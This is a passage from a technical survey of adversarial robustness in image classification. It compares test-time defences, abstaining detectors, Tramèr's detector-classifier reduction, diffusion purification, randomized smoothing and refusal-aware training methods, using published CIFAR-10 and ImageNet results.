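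On the CIFAR-10 network that Pesso and colleagues also used, Hedge Defense raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.1% to 67.5%. Random noise alone raised it to 61.9%. When Wu and colleagues required an image to be classified correctly under all nine attacks in their test, the gain was smaller, from 60.1% to 63.1%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by about one point.

On a network without adversarial training, Hedge Defense's benefit depended heavily on the attack. It raised accuracy from 0.8% to 74.7% against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, but accuracy against PGD stayed at zero. DeepFool leaves the image just beyond the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can bring it back, while PGD pushes it further past the boundary. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), an independent study, groups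 Hedge Defense with methods that try to purify the input before classifying it.

A later method measures how far the input has to move instead of how probable a label becomes. In *Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification*, Blau, Ganz and colleagues (2025) take 30 steps toward each label, with a penalty for moving far from the original image, and predict the label that required the shortest move. They expect a move toward the true label to change the image least because, on adversarially trained networks, steps toward a label tend to add visible features of that category.

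On the largest CIFAR-10 network tested, with a radius of 8/255, the method raised robust accuracy from 65.9% to 72.0% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.1% to 88.2%. The gains were larger when the attacker used a kind of change not used in training. For one network trained against changes of limited ℓ2 length, the method raised robust accuracy from 29.0% to 51.7% when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8/255.

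Accuracy on unaltered images fell more with 100 categories. On CIFAR-100, it dropped from 69.2% to 59.8%, while robust accuracy rose from 36.9% to 44.7%. Considering only the most probable labels saved time and raised accuracy to 62.5% on unaltered images and robust accuracy to 46.1%. In all these main results, the attacker targeted the underlying network and ignored the defence. Blau and colleagues considered an attack on the full method computationally impossible, so the figures only measure how it performs against uninformed attackers.

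### Detectors that attack the test input

Some detectors attack an input before deciding whether to refuse it. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes three. Attack as Defense counts how many steps a new attack takes to change the label, and AttackDist measures how large the change to the input has to be. The third repeats Carlini and Wagner's attack and counts the iterations. All three rely on the tendency of adversarial examples to lie close to a decision boundary, where a second attack succeeds easily.

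These detectors therefore share the weaknesses of the confidence rule, and an attacker may evade them by pushing the input well past the boundary. *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (2020) uses directions instead of distances. It takes one ordinary example of the predicted category for comparison and trains a detector on the angles between the directions an attack would follow.

Morimoto and colleagues argue that refusing an input is sometimes not enough. A car that ignores any road sign it detects as altered may drive past a stop sign, while a car that stops whenever it detects tampering may halt in front of a speed limit sign. They therefore try to recover the original label. Once a detector has flagged an input, they attack it again, reducing the probability of the current label until the label changes, and return the new label.

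Morimoto and colleagues tested this method on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using seven attacks and three ways of attacking again. They used 1,000 adversarial examples for each combination, and the method recovered the original label for 91% to 100% of them. The attacks were untargeted and often left the image close to the boundary with its original category. They expect recovery to be harder after a targeted attack toward a label the network had considered very unlikely.

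Every input in that test was adversarial. The method changes the label of every input it receives, so if the detector wrongly flags an ordinary image that the network labelled correctly, the new label will be wrong. Abstaining on that image would be a false abstention but not an error.

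## Tests of detectors and test-time defences against informed attackers

A defence's measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. An attack can fail because no harmful change exists within the radius or because it missed one, and the score is the same either way. Attacks are more likely to miss harmful changes when the defence computes gradients or runs a search at test time.

Most strong attacks follow gradients, and the sign function in Adversarial pNML largely hides them. A defence that rounds numbers or runs many steps can also make the gradient vanish or point in a useless direction, even though inputs that fool the system still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. Defences that use random numbers cause a similar problem because the gradient changes from one run to the next.

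Slow defences also take a lot of computing time to test. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a defence that cleans images with a generative model processed only 16 images a day on each A100 graphics processor. At that rate, one processor would need more than a year and a half to attack a test set of 10,000 images.

These problems have misled researchers many times. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, seven of nine defences at a 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, and other researchers got past all seven. A later study broke all thirteen defences it examined from 2018 to 2020.

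### Ten early detectors

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors of adversarial examples against three kinds of attackers: those who did not know about the detector, those who knew its design but not its parameters, and those who knew both. The fully informed attackers could evade all ten. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

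One detector was an extra network that used the classifier's internal activations to detect attacks. It caught 99% of the examples made by simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that also wasn't designed to evade the detector, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. An informed attacker evaded it completely with changes too small to see.

Another detector measured ensemble disagreement using a single network. It ran the network 30 times, switching off random parts each time, and refused the input if the outputs varied too much. It caught 75% of adversarial digits and 95% of adversarial CIFAR-10 photographs when the attacker did not know about it. It still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They traced the failure to the quantity their attack was optimizing, and optimizing a different quantity got past the detector. Had they stopped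 after the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly secure.

Detectors can also respond to peculiarities of one dataset. The statistical difference that one detector found between ordinary and adversarial digits came from the border pixels, which are almost always black in ordinary digits. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

### Nine defences that adapt at test time

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested nine defences that run an optimization or another iterative procedure on each test input. Seven purify the input, meaning they alter it before the network classifies it. The other two adapt the model by changing its internal activations. Of the nine, seven rely on an additional network, three use randomness, and one needs a collection of extra images.

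The attacker knew everything about each defence except its random numbers. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 (2/255 for closed-loop control). The last column compares the time per prediction with the underlying network's.

| Defence | Reported by its developers | Measured by Croce and colleagues | Underlying network alone | Running time |
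|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF: passes features through a stable differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control: corrects internal activations | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Hedge Defense: raises the loss of all labels at once | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary: raises confidence in the predicted label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification: makes the outputs for two modified copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
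| ATLD+: moves the input toward what a jointly trained network judges unaltered | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier: does the same with a separate add-on network | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive reversal: restores structure typical of natural images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adaptive denoising: adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

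Croce and colleagues concluded that none of the nine significantly improved on static defences, meaning networks that do no extra optimization at test time. Five started from an adversarially trained network, but none of them improved on it and four made it slightly worse. The other four started from networks with little or no robustness. Adaptive denoising raised robust accuracy from zero to 33.7%, but the static adversarially trained networks in the table score between 49% and 67%.

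The anti-adversary could not have worked even in principle, because it makes the network more confident in the label it already prefers, which does not change the answer. Its developers tested it with an attack that sees only the returned labels. This attack lowered accuracy just slightly, from 88.0% on unaltered images to 86.0%, both with and without the defence. Croce and colleagues used a more efficient attack of the same kind, which lowered accuracy to 66.6% in both cases.

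AutoAttack, a standard attack program, returns the original image when it fails to fool a network, which inflated several of the reported results. Researchers who attacked the underlying network and then passed the resulting images to the defended system were therefore testing it mostly on unaltered images. SODEF scored 60.9% in such a test, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues kept the most damaging change they had found for each image.

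Correcting this error did not remove Hedge Defense's apparent gain over the CIFAR-10 network that Carmon and others trained. Under corrected attacks on the underlying network, accuracy was 59.2% without the defence and 65.5% with it. When Croce and colleagues also attacked the defence itself, accuracy with the defence fell to 59.2%.

Adversarial pNML was not among the nine defences, nor is it in the study's list of 14 others. It started from the same network as Hedge Defense, and its reported gain was 3.7 points. The reported gains for Hedge Defense were 2 to 4 points, and none of its gain on that network survived. This casts doubt on Adversarial pNML's gain but doesn't refute it, because the two methods alter the input differently. The argument against the anti-adversary doesn't apply to Adversarial pNML, which can change the network's answer. But the anti-adversary's 86.0% under a label-only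 attack confirms that the similar test by Pesso and colleagues proves little.

### What a sound evaluation requires

A 2019 checklist by Carlini and others is the usual starting point. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it, evaluators should design attacks for the particular defence, use several different kinds of attack, and check that each attack has run long enough to stop improving. AutoAttack automates part of this, but it was built for static models. Croce and colleagues add standards for defences that adapt at test time:

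- The defended system should be more robust than the underlying network under attacks that need no gradients.
- It should also withstand the most damaging changes found for the underlying network, including those that did not quite fool it.
- If the defence is random, the evaluator should average over many runs or fix the random numbers.
- An attack designed for the defence should do at least as well as one that ignores it.
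- Any gain in robustness should be weighed against the extra computation.

A many-step attack should also be stronger than a one-step attack. In the original tests of self-supervised purification, the one-step attack was often stronger, a warning sign that the developers had overestimated robustness.

A system that can refuse inputs needs a score that covers both the classifier's errors and the detector's refusals, which neither an error rate nor a detection rate does alone. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) therefore counts an attack as successful only if the classifier gives a wrong label and the detector accepts the input.

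Developers now often test their own defences against informed attackers. For example, *ATAC* (2025), which corrects inputs to the image-and-text model CLIP, gave its attackers access to every component, including the threshold that triggers a correction. But developers can follow a checklist for these tests and still miss the strongest attacks.

### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to an input and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's change as well. Its developers followed Croce and colleagues' recommendations and tested it against several kinds of attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 70.64%.

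That figure has fallen with each better test. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) measured 46.84% using gradients through the full defence. The same defence scored 81.45% with the shortcut that Pesso and colleagues also used, which treats the altered image as equal to the original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the shortcut works well for blurring or JPEG compression, which barely change an image, but poorly for diffusion models, which noticeably change even ordinary images.

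In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found further errors in the code that earlier researchers had used to compute gradients. They also objected to judging an attack on one random purification, since an attacker can often submit the same image again. In their tests with a larger classifier, DiffPure labelled 17.19% of attacked images correctly in all ten purifications, compared with 89.06% of unaltered images. A majority vote over the ten raised accuracy on attacked images to 39.45%.

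Accuracy under attack fell much further for MimicDiffusion, a newer defence. The MimicDiffusion paper had reported 92.67%, but its gradient calculation left out the only path by which the input affected the result. With correct gradients, Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73% when all 128 purifications had to be classified correctly, and 25.78% with a majority vote.

Kassis and colleagues then replaced the limit on changes to each pixel with a limit on how different the image looks, by a standard measure of visual similarity. This allowed smooth changes across many pixels, which random noise does not easily hide. Robust accuracy was between 0% and 3.13% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even with majority voting. Adding adversarial training did not help: robust accuracy was 0.78% in the one case they tried. *TARO* (May 2026) also measured 0.0% for two diffusion purifiers under this attack. It proposes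 a defence that did substantially better in its developers' own tests.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that there is a limit to how much larger the changes handled by detectors can be than those handled by classifiers. Researchers had long expected detectors to handle much larger changes, because detecting an attack seems easier than finding the correct label.

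In his definition, a detector is a classifier that can also refuse an input. It is robust at radius ε on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or refuses. The requirement to label x correctly rules out detectors that refuse everything. A detector can refuse an altered image without penalty, however small the change, although other measures do penalise such refusals.

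Given such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never refuses.

1. Run the detector on the received input z. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search all inputs within distance ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

The classifier is correct whenever the detector is robust at ε on x and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 always finds an accepted input, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it. Any accepted input the search finds is within ε/2 of z, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. The detector gives the correct label to every input it accepts in that range, so the classifier returns the correct label. The classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is therefore at least the detector's at ε.

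For example, take the threshold learner with a gap between 0.20 and 0.35, and suppose the original input is 0.45, which is positive, and ε is 0.24. The attacker can move the input no lower than 0.21, so the learner either answers "positive" or refuses. If the attacker moves it by half of ε, to 0.33, the learner refuses, but the search from 0.21 to 0.45 finds accepted inputs only from 0.35 upward, and all of them are positive.

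The search is easy on a line but impractical for a neural network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and there is no known shortcut for searching the complicated region of inputs that a network accepts. Failing to find an input also does not prove that none exists. Tramèr's classifier is therefore useful for reasoning about detectors but not for labelling images.

Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector refuses an input z if the classifier gives a different label to any input within ε/2 of z. Suppose it accepts some z within ε of x. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of z, so it has the same label as z. It is also within ε/2 of x, so that label is correct if the classifier is robust at x. The detector also refuses some ordinary images, and its accuracy on ordinary images equals the classifier's robust accuracy.

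If we ignore computation, the two results together mean that abstention can at most double the radius at which a given robust accuracy is possible. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison scored 85% at a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 79% at 4/255. A detector could therefore reach 85% at 4/255, but a higher score would imply that a classifier with more than 85% robust accuracy exists at 2/255.

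The construction needs no extra training data. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) builds on this to show that a learner can need fewer training examples to be robust within a fixed radius if it sees the test inputs and may refuse to classify them.

### Checking what detectors claim

Tramèr applied his theorem to 14 published detectors. For each, he compared the reported performance at radius ε with the highest robust accuracy of any known classifier at ε/2. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he subtracted the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary mistakes from 100%. For 12 of the 14, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known. The table shows six of the claims.

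| Images | Radius ε | Detector's claim at ε | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.2 (ℓ2) | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (ℓ2) | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 (ℓ∞) | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (ℓ∞) | 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 (ℓ∞) | 76% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 66% | 79% |

Only the last of these claims is plausible by this test. A claim can pass the test and still be false. Failing does not strictly refute a claim either, because a classifier with unlimited time to search might be more robust than any we can run. Tramèr doubts this because adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that classifiers lack data rather than computing power. Most of the 14 detectors had also been tested only against attacks that did not try to evade them, and other researchers later broke many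 of them.

One detector for handwritten digits was claimed to work well against attacks within an ℓ2 radius of 8.9. This is impossible because the radius is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can replace one digit with another.

Results for certified defences closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in the comparison had a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

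Recent detectors still do poorly when the attacker targets them directly. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four standard detectors and their own, which they call a verifier. It is a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on examples designed to fool both. The system refuses an input if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label. The table shows how often the detectors accepted images that had fooled the classifier.

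| Detector | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy (uses the scores of all labels) | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Distance from typical features | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, ℓ2 attack | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

All rows except the last use an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the kind of change the verifier had trained on. The verifier wrongly refused 5% to 6% of ordinary images. Without training on such changes, attackers got past it 99.8% of the time on CIFAR-10. So a second network's disagreement helps against an informed attacker only if that network has learned to resist the attacker, and the protection may not extend to other kinds of change.

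The verifier's result passes Tramèr's check. On CIFAR-10, subtracting the verifier's missed attacks, its false alarms and the classifier's ordinary errors from 100% leaves about 30%, far below the 79% robust accuracy of the best known classifier at half the radius.

*A Few Large Shifts* reports much higher figures. One component of its detector gave a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23% under informed attacks, but adding another raised this to about 93%, with 5% false alarms. By Tramèr's argument, this implies that there is a classifier that stays correct at half the radius on about 88% of the images the network normally gets right. The developers used two kinds of gradient attack on the system, but their gradient-free attack targeted only the classifier's predictions, so it could not reveal gradient masking in the detector.

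### Inputs outside a small radius

The theorem applies only when the size of the attacker's changes obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that this excludes adversarial patches, where the attacker replaces one connected area of the image and the size of the change is the number of pixels in that area. The theorem also places no limit on methods such as Rejectron, which let the attacker submit any input.

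The theorem also defines errors by the label of the original image, as stability loss does. The consistent selective strategy's guarantee concerns the label of the input it receives, so the factor of two does not limit it. If a picture belongs to none of the classifier's categories, any label the classifier returns is wrong, so it can avoid an error only by refusing to answer.

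## Comparison with adversarial training and certified defences

Adversarial training and certified defences are meant to give the right label even under attack, provided the attacker's change to the input stays within a given radius. Abstention based on disagreement leaves some inputs unlabelled, but in the realizable case it doesn't require a limit on the size of the change.

### Adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

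Adversarial training looks for network weights w that minimize the average, over the training examples, of

max L(w; x + v, y), taken over all changes v of size at most ε.

Here L is the network's loss on the changed input when y is the correct label. Computing this maximum exactly is impractical for most neural networks, so training approximates it at every step with an attack such as PGD. The attack may miss the worst change, so this training doesn't prove that the network is robust.

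Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared ordinary networks with 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores networks under AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust model for each kind of test, and its last column gives the accuracy of the best network without adversarial training.

| Images and radius | Robust accuracy | Unaltered images | Unaltered images, best ordinary network |
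|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 (ℓ2) | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 (ℓ∞) | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Larger networks trained on web-scale image collections have scored higher on ImageNet. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, and 95.76% accuracy on unaltered images.

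Much of that result came from extra data. Wu, Song and colleagues used 50 million artificial images generated by a diffusion model. In a shorter experiment with a smaller network, accuracy under PGD was 56.9% after training on real images alone and 73.8% when 90% of the training images were artificial. Their largest network trained for 10,000 passes on a large cluster of specialised processors, at about three batches of 1,024 images per second. If each pass covered 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, training took about 43 hours. Once trained, the network runs only once per input.

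Adversarial training also causes errors on ordinary images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model mislabels 6.4% of them, about 13 times as many as the best ordinary network. Part of this difference comes from network design. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one.

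An abstaining learner also does worse on ordinary inputs, but when it refuses, the user at least knows that it has no answer. The user of an adversarially trained network can't tell from a label alone that it is wrong.

### Randomized smoothing and its refusals

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the underlying classifier gives the leading label to a noisy copy with probability p, which is above one half. Then no change with an ℓ2 length below

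R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 for p = 90% and 0.58 for p = 99%.

The formula holds because a change to the input shifts all of its noisy copies by the same amount. The shift takes the most copies from the leading label when a flat boundary, at right angles to the shift, separates that label's copies from all the others. Even then, the leading label keeps more than half of the copies until the shift reaches R.

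The system can only estimate p from a sample, so it abstains when chance could easily explain the leading label's margin. If 100 copies split 55 to 45 between two labels, the system should abstain, because fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly 37% of the time. If 1,000 copies split 550 to 450, that probability is only 0.2%, so the system can answer. Black and colleagues apply the same kind of test to the votes of separately trained networks.

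More computation therefore removes most of these refusals. It cannot remove the threshold learner's refusal on the input 0.28, because the training data are consistent with both labels there. A smoothed classifier may answer confidently on an input whose label the training data do not determine, because one classifier labels all the noisy copies.

Large radii require a lot of noise. Suppose σ is 0.25 and all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label. With 99.9% confidence, p is then at least 99.993%, which gives a radius of 0.95. But an attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a change of length 1.74. The system could certify that length by adding more noise, but this would hide more of the picture and make the classifier less accurate. The system also has to run the network 100,000 times for each certificate.

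Researchers score certified defences by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a defence labels correctly with a proof that no perturbation of size up to ε changes the label. The best certified accuracy in Tramèr's 2022 comparison, 39% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, was about half the best robust accuracy measured under attack. This gap may arise partly because attacks miss some adversarial examples and partly because the proof methods fail to certify some inputs that are robust.

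### Checking every input the attacker could have started from

*Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) defines a selective classifier for attackers with a known perturbation radius γ. It returns a label for a received input z if an ordinary classifier h gives that same label to every input from which the attacker could have produced z. Otherwise it abstains.

When the method answers, it gives the label h would have given to the original input, because the original is among the inputs it checked. If h gives the same label to every input within 2γ of x, the method never refuses an altered version of x, because every possible original lies within that range.

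Suppose h is the threshold 0.275 and γ is 0.05. The selective classifier abstains on 0.30, which could have come from either side of the threshold. It answers "positive" on 0.34, since every possible original is above 0.29. If the true threshold is 0.34 and the original was 0.32, this answer is wrong. The guarantee is only that an answer matches h's label for the original, and that label can be wrong. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues' condition for stability loss is stricter because it requires every consistent hypothesis, not just h, to give all the possible originals the same label.

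Blum and colleagues use these refusals to build a classifier that rarely refuses. They start with a learner whose classifiers are robust at radius 2γ on only a small share β of inputs.

1. Train a classifier and turn it into a selective classifier.
2. Collect new training examples for which an attacker could make every selective classifier so far abstain.
3. Train the next classifier on those examples, and repeat.
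4. For a new input, ask the selective classifiers in order and return the first answer.

Each round makes at least a share β of the remaining inputs robust, so ln(2/ε)/β rounds are enough to reduce the final robust error to ε. With β = 10% and ε = 10%, that is 30 rounds. The method requires up to 1,200 times as many examples as the original learner needs for one classifier. The original learner must also keep its ordinary error below 0.5% in every round, even though later rounds contain only the inputs that were difficult for earlier classifiers. Neural networks may not satisfy this condition.

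Blum and colleagues show that the doubled radius is necessary by constructing a problem where a learner is robust at radius γ on half the inputs and makes no ordinary errors, yet no method can learn the problem robustly. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, discusses this work alongside Rejectron, which he helped develop.

### Training a network to abstain under attack

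Checking every possible original is impractical for a neural network, but an attack can approximate the check. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) tested a simple version with an adversarially trained network. The system attacked each test input within a radius γ and abstained if the attack changed the label.

They proved how γ affects errors when the check is exact. Let F(r) be the share of ordinary inputs that the network either mislabels or labels correctly but less than r from its decision boundary. The system mislabels or refuses a share F(γ) of ordinary inputs. An attacker with radius ε can cause an accepted wrong answer on at most a share F(ε − γ), because the attacker must push the input at least γ past the boundary.

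The check requires an attack on every input, so Laidlaw and Feizi also trained a network that decides for itself. Their method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), adds "abstain" to the network's list of labels. On an ordinary image, training rewards only the correct label. On an attacked image x′, it uses the loss

−ln( p(correct label on x′) + p(abstain on x′) ),

so either response is acceptable. If the network gives the correct label 10% and abstention 85%, the loss is 0.05. If it gives a wrong label 90%, the loss is at least 2.3. A weight λ sets how much the attacked images count.

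The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The last column gives the share of images for which an attack made the system answer wrongly instead of abstaining.

| System | Correct, unaltered | Refused, unaltered | Wrong, unaltered | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Attack check, γ = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
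| Attack check, γ = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 82.1% | 3.7% | 14.2% | 55.2% |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
| CARL, λ = 4 | 54.3% | 45.3% | 0.4% | 13.9% |

Both methods had to refuse nearly half of the ordinary images to reduce successful attacks to between 12% and 14%. CARL's advantage over the attack check is small in these figures, but the two were tested differently. Laidlaw and Feizi counted an image as a failure for CARL if any of six attacks succeeded, and they designed those attacks to avoid abstention. At λ = 4, the strongest attack succeeded on 11.3% of images, and at least one of the six succeeded on 13.9%. The attack check was tested only against PGD, so its robustness may be overestimated.

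CARL networks also abstained on pure noise, which they never saw in training. They abstained on nearly all of it at every setting in the paper except λ = 1/2 with the loss above, where they abstained on none.

### How much a refusal should cost

Laidlaw and Feizi do not penalise a refusal if the attacker has altered the input at all, and neither does Tramèr's definition of a robust detector. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that a system can score well under this rule and still be easy to disable.

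Their example is CCAT, a method that trains a network to be unsure about attacked images and then refuses to classify images when its confidence is low. On handwritten digits at a radius of 0.4, CCAT had a robust accuracy of 75.5% and refused only 1.8% of unaltered images. But for 99.3% of the test images, changing each pixel by at most 0.02, about 5 brightness levels out of 255, was enough to make CCAT refuse. An attacker could therefore make it refuse almost any digit with a barely noticeable change.

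This matters most when a refusal is disruptive, for example when a person has to take over from a self-driving car because it refused to classify a slightly altered speed limit sign.

Chen and colleagues propose a cost that depends on the size r of the change. The learner loses 1 for a wrong label. For a refusal it might lose

(1 − r/ε)^t,

where t controls how quickly the cost falls. With t = 1 and ε = 0.4, refusing an unaltered image costs 1, refusing a change of 0.02 costs 0.95, and refusing a change of 0.3 costs 0.25. The attacker chooses the change that costs the learner most. By this measure CCAT's average loss is at least 0.94, although free refusals would put it at about 0.25.

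Users may disagree about how heavily to penalise refusals, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting robust accuracy as a curve over α, which runs from 0 to 1. A wrong label always counts as an error, and a refusal counts as one if the image was changed by no more than αε, where ε is the attacker's radius. At α = 0, the only refusals that count are those of unaltered images, as in Tramèr's definition. At α = 1, every refusal within the attacker's radius counts, which gives ordinary robust accuracy. For CCAT, robust accuracy falls from 75.5% at α = 0 to at most 0.7% at α = 0.05.

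They also prove how much refusal can help when there are two labels. Their construction takes a classifier that always answers and refuses every input within δε of its boundary. An attacker can then succeed in two ways. The first is to push an input into the refused strip with a change of at most αε, which requires the original input to lie within (α + δ)ε of the boundary. The second is to push it through the strip to the other side with a change of at most ε, which requires the original input to lie within (1 − δ)ε. The error with refusal is therefore no higher than the original classifier's robust error at the larger of these two radii.

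The best choice of δ is (1 − α)/2, which makes both radii equal to (1 + α)ε/2. If the system can refuse altered inputs without penalty, it needs to be robust only at half the attacker's radius, as in Tramèr's reduction. If it must answer after changes of up to a fifth of the attacker's radius, the required radius rises to 0.6ε, and if it must answer after changes of up to half, to 0.75ε. Refusal is therefore most useful when users can tolerate refusals after small changes.

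CPR, a defence by Chen and colleagues, combines adversarial training with a rule that refuses an input when predictions near it are inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the total loss from errors and refusals by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, including under attacks not used in training.

Refusals can also count against the consistent selective strategy on the curve, for example when an attacker moves a positive input in the threshold example from 0.36 to 0.34.

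### Evidential adversarial training

Refusal works well only if a network is less certain about its wrong answers than about its correct ones. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, found that adversarial training does not reliably produce this ordering. They compared six existing training methods on CIFAR-10 using the same network design. One newer method, IKL-AT, had higher average accuracy than standard adversarial training (69.9% vs. 68.1%) but was slightly worse at ranking its errors as uncertain.

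In one set of tests, three strong methods had to refuse between 74% and 82% of the images to keep errors to 5% of their answers under attack.

Their own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), makes the network output a non-negative amount of evidence for each label. It adds 1 to each amount and divides by the total to get probabilities. With three labels, evidence of 17, 0 and 0 gives probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, while evidence of 1, 0 and 0 gives 50%, 25% and 25%. With no evidence, all labels are equally probable. The system refuses an input when the probabilities are too evenly spread.

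On ordinary images, training rewards evidence for the correct label and penalises evidence for the others. It also searches for the small change to each image that most disturbs the evidence, and penalises that disturbance. The disturbance is the change in the logarithms of the amounts of evidence, where adding 0.1 to a logarithm multiplies the amount by about 1.1. Sournac and colleagues prove that if an attack shifts none of these logarithms by more than 0.1, it changes each probability by a factor of at most 1.22.

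The table shows results at a radius of 8/255, averaged over three training runs. The last column is the share of all attacked images that the system answers wrongly, averaged over all refusal rates. A network with 55% robust accuracy would score about 10% if it refused all its errors before any correct answers, and about 22% if it refused at random.

| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Average wrong answers under attack |
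|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3% |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 11.3% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3% |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7% |

EV-AT did best on unaltered images and on the combined measure, which averages results over attacked and unaltered images, although IKL-AT was slightly more robust. EV-AT's combined score, averaged over four ways of preparing the training images, was 6.5%, compared with 7.7% for TRADES-AWP, the best existing method.

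Some of the gain comes from an older technique, adversarial weight perturbation, which trains a network to tolerate small harmful changes to its weights. In one set of tests, removing it worsened EV-AT's combined score from 6.7% to 8.2%, close to the 8.5% of TRADES-AWP, which also uses it. The networks were also much less robust than the leaderboard's best.

The main tests used AutoAttack and PGD, which are designed to cause wrong labels. An attacker who knew the refusal rule would also try to make the wrong label look certain, as CARL's attackers did. EV-AT trains against changes that disturb its evidence, so it may resist such an attacker better than the other methods. The results in the table do not measure this.

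EV-AT also abstains when there is strong evidence for two labels at once, and it does not check whether another network that fits the training data would disagree.

### Large movements in random feature directions

The defences above, apart from the consistent selective strategy, assume the attacker makes a small change. But a small change to an image can cause a large change in the features a network computes from it. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, study the case where the change in the features can be arbitrarily large.

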